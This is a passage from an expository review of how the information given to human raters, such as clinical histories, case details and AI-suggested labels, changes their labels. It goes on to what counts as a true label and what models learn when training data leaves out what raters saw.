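The area under the ROC curve is the probability that a reader finds a randomly chosen abnormal scan more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect discrimination. Readers who become more willing to call scans abnormal find more disease but also raise more false alarms, and that change alone doesn't affect the area. The rise from 0.75 to 0.84 therefore means that the eight radiologists in Song and colleagues' experiment got better at telling abnormal scans from normal ones.

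The jump from 38% to 84% in the last row is harder to interpret because Doubilet and Herman's experiment had only seven cases, and the readers also reported nine abnormalities that weren't there, all of which the history had suggested. Babcook, Norman and Coblentz tested directly whether a history can mislead readers, using children's chest X-rays that were difficult to interpret. When a normal X-ray came with a history that suggested a lung infection, radiologists saw significantly more signs of infection in it. False alarms rose and overall performance fell slightly.

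The timing of the history mattered in an experiment by Berbaum and colleagues, in which nine readers looked at 64 X-rays of children's chests and abdomens under three conditions. The area under the curve was 0.675 with no history, 0.693 when the history came after the reader had viewed the X-ray, and 0.745 when it came before. Only the last was a significant improvement. So the history seems to have helped by guiding where readers looked, and it did little when they used it only to reconsider what they had already seen. This fits the finding that readers do better when told exactly where a limb hurts.

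General background sometimes makes no difference. Cooperstein and colleagues found no significant change when five readers interpreted 247 chest X-rays with a clinical history, and von Kummer and colleagues found none when readers of brain scans learned which side of a stroke patient's body was weak. Wrong information can make reports less accurate. Leslie, Jones and Goddard had radiologists read CT scans before and after seeing the referral. The referral contained a mistake in five cases, and in three of those the report became less accurate after the radiologist saw it.

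Health Imaging's *What impact do clinical histories have on radiologists' diagnostic performance?* reports that a newer review by Yapp and colleagues found 22 experiments. Clinical history improved radiologists' performance in 15, made no significant difference in six and reduced it in one.

These results favor clinical information, but the experiments have weaknesses. Castillo and colleagues gave them a median quality score of four out of nine, and only one had a control group. *Radiology reporting* describes a typical experiment by Tudor, in which five experienced radiologists were right 77% of the time without clinical information and 80% of the time with it. They did the readings without it first and those with it five months later, so something else that changed in between may explain some of the three-point gain. The benefit may also depend on the reader's experience. In *Value of Clinical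 Information on Radiology Reports in Oncological Imaging*, a trainee gained more from clinical information than two experienced radiologists did, but a single trainee is limited evidence.

### Forensic examiners and the case file

Forensic researchers have mostly studied information that is false or assigned at random. Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006), in *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications*, tested five fingerprint experts with an average of 17 years' experience. Each had agreed to be tested at some point over the next year without knowing when. A colleague then showed each expert a pair of prints and said it was the pair that the FBI had wrongly matched in the Madrid train bombing case. The prints actually came from a real investigation, and the same expert had declared them a match about five years earlier. Two other experts had confirmed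 the match without being given any background story.

The experts were told to ignore the story and judge only the prints. Three of the five now called their pair a definite non-match, one said there was not enough information to decide, and one again called it a match. Dror and colleagues didn't test what happens when experts re-examine an old pair without a story, so some of these changes might have happened anyway. Still, ordinary inconsistency can't easily explain why three of five experts switched from a match to a definite non-match.

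Later experiments found smaller effects. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (Stewart and Kukucka, 2025) describes one in which fingerprint examiners reversed 17% of their own past judgements after learning that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi. It also cites experiments in which case information swayed examiners more when the prints were difficult. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* cites a systematic review by Cooper and Meterko, which counted 29 studies in 14 forensic disciplines that found an influence of confirmation bias.

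In their own experiment, Stewart and Kukucka asked 149 members of the public to compare a robber's face with three candidates from a supposed facial recognition search. None of the candidates was the robber. In one task, the researchers randomly assigned each candidate a background: earlier convictions for similar crimes, being in prison at the time, or military service. Participants most often identified the candidate with the convictions as the robber. In the other task, each candidate had a randomly assigned confidence score, supposedly from the software. Participants rated the face with the top score as most similar to the robber's (4.2 out of 7, against 3.2 for the face with the lowest score), but they were about equally likely to identify any of the three as the robber. Most participants did badly on a memory check for this information, which may have weakened both effects.

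These experiments assigned the background information at random, so it couldn't improve anyone's accuracy. They show that people are easy to influence, but not whether true information would help them. A real confession usually is evidence that the suspect left the print, but whether an examiner should use it depends on what the examiner's answer is for. *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility* models an examiner who calls a match when the similarity between two prints passes a threshold, and who moves that threshold in response to the case.

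A simple example with invented numbers shows the difficulty. Suppose similarity scores for prints from different people follow a bell curve centred on 0, and scores for prints from the same person follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. An examiner who thinks the prints are equally likely to come from the same person or from different people should report a match when the score is above 1. This threshold accepts 84% of pairs from the same person and 16% of pairs from different people, so a reported match is 5.3 times as likely if the suspect left the print as if someone else did.

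Now the examiner hears that the suspect confessed, and knows that 90% of suspects who confess did leave the print. The best threshold drops to about −0.1, and the error rate for these suspects falls from 16% to 7%, as Good's argument implies. But the examiner now accepts 98% of true matches and 54% of false ones, so a reported match is only 1.8 times as likely if the suspect left the print as if they didn't. A jury that knows about the confession will count it a second time, because the examiner has already counted it, and so learns much less from the fingerprint than it thinks. And if only half of confessions pointed to the right person, the new threshold would raise the error rate from 16% to 28%.

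The same thing can happen in a labelling project. If raters use the author's party to label a tweet and engineers then give a classifier the party as well, the party counts twice. The labels may judge the author's views more accurately but be less useful as evidence about the tweet.

### Labels and critiques from AI

Many projects now save time by having an AI system suggest a label for a person to accept or correct. The suggestion is part of the information condition, but unlike a patient's history, it is already an answer. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested how 2,784 online workers in the US handled such suggestions. Each worker saw ten tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse gas emissions figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, and judged whether the figure was correct. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves to control the errors,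 and experts had already established the correct answers.

The researchers varied three things at random. Half the workers had to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggestion, while the other half only had to reject it. The first three suggestions were either all correct or all incorrect. Half the workers could earn a bonus of £0.75, on top of £1.95, if they finished in the most accurate 10%. The researchers scored only the last seven tables, four with incorrect suggestions and three with correct ones. *Undercorrection* is the share of incorrect suggestions that a worker accepts, and *overcorrection* is the share of correct suggestions that a worker rejects.

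Workers who had to supply the right figure rejected fewer suggestions, so they undercorrected more and overcorrected less. These changes roughly cancelled out, with accuracy at 68% with this requirement and 66% without it, and the difference disappeared in a regression that controlled for workers' characteristics. The first three suggestions had no meaningful effect on how workers treated the rest, and the bonus had no meaningful effect either. Beck and colleagues suggest that the workers may already have been doing their best, or that the bonus was too small and too hard to win.

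Workers' attitudes to AI made more difference. About 1,200 of them had answered a survey on the subject a week earlier. Beck and colleagues found that those who liked AI and automation less rejected more suggestions. These workers overcorrected more but undercorrected less, and they were more accurate overall.

I would expect that to depend on how good the AI is.

Four of the seven scored suggestions were wrong, which gives an advantage to people who distrust them. Suppose a sceptic misjudges 30% of the right suggestions and 30% of the wrong ones, while a more trusting worker accepts 40% of the wrong suggestions and rejects 20% of the right ones. With four wrong suggestions in seven, the sceptic is right 70% of the time and the trusting worker 69%. If only one suggestion in ten were wrong, the sceptic would still score 70%, but the trusting worker would score 78%.

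Neither attitude helps with a question that the worker doesn't understand. Workers caught 82% of the figures with a misspelt or invented number and about 77% of those taken from the wrong cell of the table. They caught only 31% of the errors that required them to apply the rules about which emissions count. In one table the suggestion was right, but workers needed specialist knowledge to see why, and only 21% accepted it. The experiment had no group that worked without suggestions, so we can't tell whether the suggestions made the labels better or worse.

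A critique gives the rater something to check as well as a verdict. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained a language model to point out bugs in code that a chatbot had written. The model caught more bugs than paid human reviewers did, but it also reported bugs that didn't exist, which could lead reviewers into mistakes they would otherwise have avoided. People working with the model caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer that didn't exist.

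### Why agreement can rise without accuracy

Raters can agree on a wrong answer because they are missing the same information or share a misleading cue. Suppose two raters choose between two labels, each labels 80% of items correctly, and their mistakes are independent. They agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of items. If both instead always follow a cue that is right 75% of the time, they agree on every item, but their accuracy falls to 75%.

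Zontul, Kaya and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Clinical Knowledge on the Evaluation of Sacroiliac Joint Radiography*, may have seen something similar. Two rheumatologists read X-rays of 64 patients with an inflammatory joint disease, then read them again three months later with clinical information. Their agreement on whether an X-ray showed definite joint damage rose from 77% to 92%, and kappa from 0.54 to 0.82. The increase came from X-rays that both doctors read as undamaged, which rose from 23 to 42, while those both read as damaged fell from 26 to 17. The clinical information might have corrected earlier false readings of damage or, as Zontul and colleagues warn, it might have given both doctors the same expectation. A radiologist had checked the joints on MRI scans, but the researchers don't report how often the X-ray readings matched the MRI results, so we can't tell which happened.

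Beck and colleagues make the same point about AI suggestions. Raters who see the same suggestion can agree because they all accept the same mistake, though some earlier researchers took high agreement as a sign that suggested labels are good.

The stance experiment allows a rough check against better labels, and in that check the agreement between raters did not show which labels would train the best classifier. Joseph and colleagues trained one classifier on the majority labels from each condition and tested them all on 318 other users, whose stance they had worked out from everything they could find. They scored the classifiers with F1, which combines how many of a candidate's supporters a classifier finds with how often it is right when it names one, and has a maximum of 1. Raters who saw only the tweet agreed as often as raters who also saw the user's two previous tweets, but the classifiers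 trained on their labels scored 0.61 and 0.71. The party labels had higher agreement, and their classifier scored 0.68. The labels from all six conditions together had the lowest agreement, and their classifier also scored 0.71. Small differences between these scores mean little, and on a second measure the party labels did slightly better than those with the previous tweets.

### Choosing what to show

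Raters seem to gain most from learning what the question is, where to look or what the item refers to. For example, knowing where a patient has pain helps them decide where to look on an X-ray, and reading the preceding comment helps them understand what a Reddit reply refers to. Raters should get this information before they see the item, since Berbaum and colleagues found that a patient's history helped little once the reader had already looked at the X-ray.

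Information that amounts to an answer, such as a party registration, a confession or an AI's suggested label, is riskier, but it can still be worth showing because it is often right. A project could collect one label before showing it and another afterwards. This costs more, but it shows how much the information changed the rater's label and keeps a label made without it. If the task is to find something small in a large item, raters may miss a lot in the first label, so it would be better to start with a cue that marks where to look without identifying what is there.

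## What is the true label if the answer depends on what was shown?

The true label is whatever the project is meant to measure, and projects that collect similar labels often have different targets. The target may be a fact about the world, the full-information label, the judgement of a reader with ordinary information, or each person's own view. Until the project's designers choose a target, nobody can say whether a rater who lacked some information made a mistake.

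### Four meanings of "true"

How someone votes doesn't depend on what a rater reads, and researchers can sometimes check labels against facts like this. *(Mis)alignment Between Stance Expressed in Social Media Data and Public Opinion Surveys* (Joseph, Shugars and colleagues, 2021) compared 1,129 Twitter users' survey answers with labels that five of the researchers gave to the users' tweets. Excluding neutral survey answers, about 25% of the users labelled anti-Trump had said in the survey that they would vote or had voted for Trump. About 30% of those labelled pro-mask or pro-vaccine had given the opposite answer. The researchers deliberately sampled users with different survey answers, so these percentages aren't error rates for Twitter as a whole.

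Some users had changed their minds, such as people who opposed the vaccine at first and later tweeted about getting it. But that doesn't explain all of the mismatch, because two survey answers from the same person matched more often than a survey answer and a tweet label did, even when the gap in time was similar.

The full-information label is the label that careful raters give after seeing everything available. In the 2017 stance experiment, Joseph and colleagues used it as a stand-in for the user's real stance. At least two researchers labelled each user separately and then discussed any disagreement. Their label could still be wrong about the person's vote. If an out-of-date party registration misled both the researchers and the raters who saw it, those raters would be wrongly scored as correct.

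A project may instead want to know how an item comes across to a reader who has the information readers normally have. Suppose someone posts a sincere compliment and most readers take it as sarcasm. For this project, "sarcastic" is the correct label, even though the author didn't mean it that way. The project has to decide what an ordinary reader sees, which might be the post alone or the whole thread.

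It can be hard for outside raters to recover a writer's own label from the text. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had 123 people label the emotions in 729 of their own social media posts. Kappa between the writers' labels and the majority label from outside raters, whether people or language models, ranged from 0 to 0.45 depending on the emotion. The writers chose the emotions they thought each post expressed, so their labels were also partly interpretations of the text.

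Finally, a label can record the rater's own view. One rater may always find "You're being ridiculous" offensive, while another may never do so. Both labels are correct if the question is what each rater thinks.

The rater who sees only the debate-night tweet and answers "neutral" has therefore misjudged its author, though the label correctly describes how the tweet reads by itself. Joseph and colleagues accept this.

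How we define the true label can reverse which raters look better. Suppose 100 tweets are all by people who support a candidate, but 40 of the tweets give no hint of it. A perfect reader who sees only the tweets labels 60 with the right candidate and 40 "neutral". A rater who also knows how each person voted labels all 100 with the right candidate. The first rater scores 60% and the second 100% if the true label is the person's stance, but these scores are reversed if it is what the tweet conveys.

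### Facts and rule violations

A project can also pick the wrong target when two questions look equivalent but produce different labels. In the experiment by Balagopalan and colleagues described earlier, labels from raters who checked items for forbidden features implied more violations than labels from raters who judged whether the items broke the rule. The two groups' labels differed significantly for 38% of the school meals, and for 63% of the meals on which the first group was most divided.

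Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when a wrong answer could harm someone. Suppose a rater thinks there is a 60% chance that a meal counts as high in sugar. Asked whether the meal is high in sugar, the rater says yes. Now suppose the rater is asked whether the meal violates a rule against high-sugar meals, and a false accusation is three times as bad as a missed violation. The rater should then report a violation only if its probability is above 3 / (3 + 1) = 75%, and so says no. Both answers are reasonable, and the rater's belief about the meal is the same in each case.

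A higher threshold for accusing people may not be the whole explanation. Raters who judged violations also reported seeing 11 of the 12 features less often. They may have chosen features to fit their verdicts, although they reported violations about as often when they considered the features first.

Balagopalan and colleagues trained image and text classifiers on each set of labels and tested them against people's judgements of violations. Classifiers trained on the factual labels were less accurate and flagged too many items. On average, they lost as much accuracy as classifiers do when 20% to 40% of their training labels are corrupted, or when they have 50% to 95% less training data. For online comments, switching to violation labels improved accuracy by 5.5%, while switching to a larger language model improved it by 2.1%. These comment results varied a lot between training runs.

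These losses assume that the violation judgements are the true labels, which makes sense for a system that enforces rules. Someone who wanted to count sugary school meals would need the factual labels, and a classifier trained on violation judgements would probably miss some of those meals.

### Labels as measurements

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, adapt a model from survey research to separate the true label from the reasons why raters depart from it. Someone who watches three hours of television a day might report two hours in one survey and four in the next. Survey researchers treat each answer as a true value plus an error. In labelling, the true value belongs to the item, and Chew and colleagues split the error into three parts. With their letters changed to match the notation above, the label that rater *i* gives item *j* on occasion *t*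 is

*r*<sub>*ijt*</sub> = *y*<sub>*j*</sub> + β<sub>*j*</sub> + ρ<sub>*i*</sub> + *e*<sub>*ijt*</sub>

Here β<sub>*j*</sub> is the item's difficulty, caused by things such as a blurred image or an ambiguous sentence. Rater bias, ρ<sub>*i*</sub>, comes from lasting traits such as strictness or lack of expertise, and situational noise, *e*<sub>*ijt*</sub>, comes from passing influences such as tiredness.

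Labels like "Clinton" and "Trump" can't be added, so Chew and colleagues treat the sum as a score. They then convert the score into the probability that the rater gives the correct label, for example with the logistic function used in reward models. Ambiguity in an item lowers the score and therefore the probability.

This version assumes one shared truth per item. To allow for people who interpret an item differently, Chew and colleagues give each rater a separate truth:

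*y*<sub>*ij*</sub> = *y*<sub>*j*</sub> + δ<sub>*ij*</sub>

The new term, δ<sub>*ij*</sub>, is rater *i*'s lasting departure from the shared interpretation of item *j*. Raters who depart in similar ways should tend to accept one another's labels. Chew and colleagues call this relational alignment and look for it in data where raters have judged each other's work.

### Testing for one truth or many

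They used *VariErr NLI*, a dataset by Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024). Four raters read 500 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. They also wrote a reason for each label. At least a month later, the same raters judged whether each of the 1,933 reasons, including their own, made sense for its label, without being told who had written it. Weber-Genzel and colleagues count a label as an error if none of the raters who chose it still accepted their own reason.

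In one pair, the first sentence said that newspaper preprints might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents each, and the second said that they can cost as much as $5. Two raters chose "neither", one chose "implies" and one chose "contradicts". In the second round, the raters who had chosen "implies" and "contradicts" rejected their own reasons, leaving only "neither".

Chew and colleagues modelled the log-odds that judge *k* accepts the label rater *i* gave to item *j*:

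log-odds = α + *u*<sub>*i*</sub> + *v*<sub>*k*</sub> + *w*<sub>*j*</sub> + *z*<sub>*ik*</sub>

The terms after the constant α stand for the rater, the judge, the item and the pairing of rater and judge. If acceptance varies mainly between items, some items are hard for everyone, which fits one shared truth. If it varies mainly between raters and pairings, that suggests groups of people who reason alike, which fits individual truths.

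| Source of variation | Variance |
|---|---|
| Judge | 1.16 |
| Item | 0.94 |
| Pairing of rater and judge | 0.23 |
| Rater who gave the label | 0.02 |

Chew and colleagues conclude that individual truths describe these data better. This is hard to reconcile with their own test, which requires the variances for raters and pairings to be much larger than the variance for items. The rater and pairing variances total 0.25, about a quarter of the item variance. The judge is the largest source of that 0.25, but a strict judge and a lenient one may well agree about what the sentences mean. In four of the 16 pairings, raters judged their own reasons. If people tend to approve of their own work, that would add to the variance between pairings even if no two raters reasoned alike.

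Their other evidence comes from modelling errors under each definition of the true label. When the true label was defined as the one whose reasons won the most approval, errors varied more between items (standard deviation 0.74) than between raters (0.30). When it was defined as the one the rater still stood by in the second round, errors varied greatly between raters (1.19) and hardly at all between items (0.05). The second result means that some raters took back many more labels than others, which could happen whether or not the true label differed between them.

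Chew and colleagues called an item ambiguous if raters had accepted reasons for more than one label. Ambiguous items had about nine times the odds of error under the first definition of error but lower odds under the second. Both results follow partly from the definition of ambiguity, because a rater who stands by a minority label helps to make the item ambiguous. The data also provide little evidence about situational noise, because the model's two "occasions" were two ways of scoring the same answer.

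### Where does the information condition fit?

Chew and colleagues' model has no term for what raters saw, and they list instructions and environment among the things they left out. The effect of an information condition must therefore end up in one of the other terms, and which one depends on how the project assigned the conditions.

If all the raters see the debate-night tweet without its author's profile, the missing profile pushes all their labels towards "neutral". This effect is part of the item's difficulty, β<sub>*j*</sub>. Because β<sub>*j*</sub> and the true label *y*<sub>*j*</sub> both depend only on the item, no number of labels can separate them. If the researchers take the raters' consensus as the truth, "neutral" becomes the true label and every rater is scored as perfectly accurate.

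Suppose two raters always see profiles and two never do, and that 30 of 100 tweets can't be understood without the profile. Raters within each pair agree on all 100 tweets, but raters from different pairs agree on only 70. Two groups with different political outlooks could produce the same pattern, so missing information could look like individual truths in Chew and colleagues' test. They warn that shared guidelines or unequal expertise could have a similar effect.

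If a project randomly assigns a condition to each label, the effect of those conditions looks like situational noise. A project that recorded the conditions can avoid this confusion by adding a term to its model for the effect of condition *c* on item *j*. It still needs a further assumption or outside evidence to decide which condition comes closest to the truth, as does any method that estimates a hidden true label from reported ones.

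### Is disagreement the signal?

Perspectivists reject the idea that every item has a single true label and treat differences between raters as information worth keeping. In *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024) argue that a rater whose label is far from the average may be the one who knows most, for example because they belong to the group that a comment insults, and that a majority vote discards their label. People can also disagree about apparently simple tasks, such as deciding whether a picture of a bird counts as a bird.

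Fleisig and colleagues acknowledge that perspectivists also have problems. They need ways to remove careless labels without removing minority opinions. Most still test their models against majority labels, partly because many systems have to give one answer. Few say openly which disagreements are acceptable. For example, a painting of a bird might reasonably be labelled "bird" or "painting", but not "cat".

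The best reply to perspectivism is that raters themselves would withdraw some of their labels on a second look. Weber-Genzel and colleagues found errors, by their definition, in 188 of the 500 items. Keeping only the labels and reasons that raters still stood by raised agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) from 0.35 to 0.50. The items came from a set on which earlier raters had disagreed, so errors may be rarer elsewhere. By the second round the raters also had new information, because they had read one another's reasons. They may have withdrawn labels because they noticed a mistake or because they gave in to a persuasive colleague.

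Some disagreement comes from missing information rather than different perspectives, and Fleisig and colleagues themselves want raters to have more context. So a project can accept much of the perspectivist case and still give every rater the same relevant information before treating any remaining disagreement as a difference of opinion.

A model with a single true label suits questions about how someone votes, but not questions about what offends people. For questions about offense, the model needs either a separate true label *y* for each person or group, or it can estimate the share of people who are offended, which has one true value even though people disagree.

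Which of these a project needs depends on why it is asking raters. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for raters' judgements. Raters may stand in for a system's designers, who can then overrule any label they disagree with. They may provide evidence, either about a fact, where one label per item makes sense, or about a community's opinions, where the share of raters who give each label matters. Or they may have the authority, as a representative sample of the public, to decide how the system should behave. In that case their decision isn't an estimate of a hidden correct answer, and disagreement among them doesn't mean their labels are bad.

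### What if there was no preference to begin with?

Defining a separate true label for each rater still assumes that the rater has a view. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that raters who compare or score chatbots' answers often don't. Some have no opinion but answer anyway, which survey researchers call a non-attitude. Others form a preference on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind, and might form a different one tomorrow.

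One rater in a public dataset scored the same exchange, a "Hello" and a polite offer of help, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. In another dataset, where raters scored how harmful prompts were, Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of prompts that asked for the same thing in different words. In 17% of cases, a rater's scores for the two versions differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. Nobody in that dataset scored the same wording twice, so it is unclear how much of the difference the wording caused.

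Ghafouri and colleagues also report that leaving out the more inconsistent raters flipped the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because they measure inconsistency by how widely a rater's scores vary among different prompts on one theme, such as privacy, relative to random selections of that rater's scores. They don't compare repeated answers to the same question. A rater who scores five privacy prompts at 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 because they range from innocent to dangerous can therefore look less consistent than one who gives all five 90. That might explain why the more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13 points higher on average.

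The flips come from simulated panels of five raters. Drawing panels only from the more consistent half of raters, instead of from all of them, changed the majority label for 17 prompts. Drawing only from the less consistent half changed it for 11. Some of these labels may have changed just because different raters voted.

Defenders of standard methods can reply that an unstable preference is still worth measuring. A rater who chooses answer A in 75% of varied situations leans towards A, and a reward model can learn that leaning. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this for many constructed preferences, but they object to training on answers that reflect no opinion or on choices that depend on wording or order.

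One proposed test for a genuine preference is whether the rater gives the same answer when only something irrelevant has changed. But changing what raters are shown often changes something relevant. A rater who prefers a chatbot's program until they learn that it doesn't run has a good reason to switch, so the switch doesn't mean that they had no preference. A project can define the true label as the rater's judgement after seeing all the relevant information, and some methods try to predict that judgement from quicker ones.

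If a rater has no view even then, there is no true label to find, but a model that assumes one exists will still produce an estimate. To find such cases, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest having each rater label 5% to 8% of their items twice, and calculate that 5% would add $250 to the cost of a $5,000 project. Raters should see the same information both times, because otherwise a rater who changes their answer after learning something new will look like one with no opinion.

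## What does a model learn when its training data leaves out what raters saw?

A model trained on pooled labels learns how often raters gave each label, averaged over the different information they were shown. If raters saw more about some kinds of items than about others, the model learns a difference between the two groups that exists only in the labels. Ordinary testing can miss this, because the test labels usually come from the same raters under the same conditions.

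### How the conditions get into the model

Training adjusts the model's probabilities, *q*(*r* | *x*), to make the recorded labels as likely as possible. For a single item, the average penalty is −Σ<sub>*r*</sub> P(*r* | *x*) log *q*(*r* | *x*), which is smallest when *q* equals P. With enough data and a flexible enough model, training therefore ends at the average over conditions introduced earlier:

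*q*(*r* | *x*) = P(*r* | *x*) = Σ<sub>*c*</sub> P(*c* | *x*) P(*r* | *x*, *c*)

When the data leaves out *c*, the right-hand side still includes it, but nobody can separate the parts of the sum afterwards.

If a project assigns conditions at random, the weights P(*c* | *x*) are the same for every item, and the model learns an average over the conditions. If the weights depend on the item, the model learns the project's assignment of conditions as though it were a property of the items.

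Suppose 40% of the posts in each of two groups, G and H, are offensive. Raters see each post in G with its whole thread and catch 90% of the offensive ones. They see each post in H without its thread and catch 60% of the offensive ones. They wrongly flag 5% of the harmless posts in both groups.

| Per 100 posts | G (thread shown) | H (post alone) |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive posts | 40 | 40 |
| Offensive posts that raters flag | 36 | 24 |
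| Harmless posts that raters flag | 3 | 3 |
| Total labelled offensive | 39 | 27 |

Raters flagged a much larger share of posts as offensive in G than in H, and a model that can tell the groups apart will reproduce the difference. It might tell them apart by topic, or because the posts in H come from a forum whose export lost the threads. If the project had shown the thread for a random half of the posts in each group, raters would have flagged 33% of both. That rate is still too low, but the labels would not show a false difference between the groups.

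Collecting more labels per post may not help, because raters may all miss the same posts. If each rater independently has a 60% chance of catching each offensive post in H, a majority vote of three raters catches 65% of them, and a very large panel catches nearly all. But if 60% of the offensive posts are obvious and the other 40% make sense only with the thread, every rater catches the same 60%, and a panel of a hundred does no better than one rater.

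Hospital records have a similar problem. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (Chang, Sjoding and Wiens, 2022) points out that datasets often count untested patients as healthy. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) writes the recorded label as the true label multiplied by *t*, which is 1 for tested patients and 0 for untested ones. Suppose 20% of the patients in each of two groups have a disease, and doctors test 80% of one group and 50% of the other without regard to who is ill. The records will show the disease in 16% of the first group and 10% of the second. A model trained on these records would rate the less tested group as healthier, which could lead to even less testing.

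### When the rater saw more than the model

A classifier that lacks some of the rater's information can still give sensible probabilities. If raters used a profile that the classifier can't see, it learns how raters tend to label tweets with similar words, and users can take a probability near 0.5 as a sign that the words alone don't determine the label. But a text generator has to write something definite. If half of its training examples make a claim that depended on hidden information, it may make the same claim about half the time, whether or not it is true.

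In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) explain the problem with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on recordings of the expert learns that each box gets opened half the time and that the opened box always contains the prize. If the model then has to choose a box itself, it picks one at random and predicts a prize with certainty, though the chance is only 50%. It makes this mistake because it treats its own choice as evidence of where the prize is, as if it had the expert's knowledge.

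The error can persist even when the model sees the results of its choices. In another of their examples, a slot machine has five arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert pulls the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. A model that imitates the expert starts by giving each arm a 20% chance of being best. After it pulls arm 3 at random, it updates as if the expert had pulled it:

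(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 60%

If the arm then gives no reward, the probability falls to 33%, which is still higher than before the pull. It should have fallen to 8%. Ortega and colleagues show three runs of this model, and in two of them it keeps returning to a wrong arm. A version that didn't treat its own pulls as evidence found the best arm in all three runs. They add that the problem is small when the model's observations reveal nearly everything the expert knew.

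The same thing happens with chest X-ray reports. Radiologists usually have the patient's earlier scans, so they write that a finding is "new" or "unchanged". A model that gets only the current image learns to write these words too. Quigley, Chauhan and colleagues (2023) suspected that such sentences teach a model to invent earlier scans, so in *Improving Medical Visual Representations via Radiology Report Generation* they deleted training sentences containing "prior" or "compar". Their model then referred to earlier reports less often. Training on the edited reports also produced a slightly better image classifier.

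Giving the model the missing information during training also helps, even if it isn't available later. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation with Rich Clinical Context*, trained one version of a model on single images and another with the earlier scans and clinical notes. They tested both versions on images alone and counted the reports containing any of 33 words or phrases that suggest a comparison over time.

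| Part of the report | Trained without context | Trained with context |
|---|---|---|
| Findings | 22.9% | 10.7% |
| Impression (the summary) | 43.8% | 25.8% |

These percentages probably overstate how many reports contained false comparisons, because the list includes words such as "increased" and "stable", which can describe a single image. But the same list applied to both versions, so the drop is good evidence that some of the baseless comparisons came from information missing in training. On images alone, the two versions were about equally accurate about the medical findings.

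Recent work on mathematical reasoning suggests that a model can also learn unwarranted confidence. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) had a language model answer maths problems with and without seeing the solution. On 100 hard problems, its answers without the solution averaged about 13,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and 183 words of doubt or checking, such as "wait" and "maybe". With the full solution, they averaged about 1,900 tokens and nine such words.

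Kim and colleagues then fine-tuned the model separately on 800 correct answers written with the solution in view and 800 written without it, and tested it without solutions. Its score on the 2024 AIME, a competition exam, was 55% before fine-tuning, 51% after training on the unaided answers and 20% after training on the aided ones. The AIME has only 30 questions, and Robert and Qader (2026) warn in *One Symptom, Three Levers* that scores on it vary a lot by chance. But on a much larger set of problems, the score also fell from 92% to 66% after training on the aided answers, compared with 91% after training on the unaided ones.

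Kim and colleagues conclude that the model imitated a style that relies on already knowing the solution. But the aided answers were also about a sixth as long, so the model might instead have done badly because it learned to stop working too soon. Every training answer was correct, so checking them for mistakes would not have revealed either problem.

Such damage depends on the task and on how much the hidden information gives away. Kim and colleagues also studied a related method, in which a copy of the model that can see extra information evaluates the model's own answers. This shortened answers and quickly improved scores in chemistry, but lowered scores in maths. The drop in maths was smaller when the copy saw only the final part of each solution, without the reasoning before it. Answers written with hints may also mention the hints. *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models*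 (2026) reports that telling a model not to mention its hints did not work.

A writer's general knowledge, when the model lacks it, can cause the same mismatch as a document only the writer can see. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) cites several controlled studies in which language models made up more facts after fine-tuning on facts they hadn't known. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) found that a model's invented answers tend to resemble the training responses to questions it couldn't answer from its own knowledge. If those responses say "I don't know", the model can learn to say so for other unfamiliar questions.

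### When the model sees more than the rater

Extra information doesn't help a model much if the raters who labelled its training data lacked that information. Raters labelled the earlier YouTube comment about disinfecting a room with a bomb acceptable when they didn't know what the video showed. If a model gets a description of each video but every rater sees only the comments, the labels don't depend on the descriptions. The model therefore learns to ignore the descriptions and labels veiled threats acceptable, as the raters did.

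If raters saw more for some items than for others, giving the model that extra information can make it worse, because the model may use it to predict which items raters didn't understand. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) illustrates this with a model that predicts new arrests as a stand-in for new crimes. If two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood, that person has probably committed fewer crimes. They are also less likely to commit another, provided the neighbourhood itself has little effect on crime. But they are more likely to be arrested again, so a model that uses the neighbourhood as an input rates them as the higher risk.

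They also prove a more general result about two models that predict the recorded label, one from some set of features and the other from those features plus one more. The first model has an equal or smaller mean squared error against the truth if, among items with the same original features, the second model's predictions are uncorrelated or negatively correlated with the true outcome. The extra feature spreads out the predictions, which adds to the squared error unless the predictions rise and fall with the true outcome.

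The two groups of posts are a simple case. If a model knows nothing about a post except its group, it predicts 0.39 for G and 0.27 for H. If it doesn't know the group either, and the groups are equally large, it predicts 0.33 for every post. The true rate is 0.40 in both groups, so the average squared distances from it are:

with the group: (0.01² + 0.13²) / 2 = 0.0085

without the group: 0.07² = 0.0049

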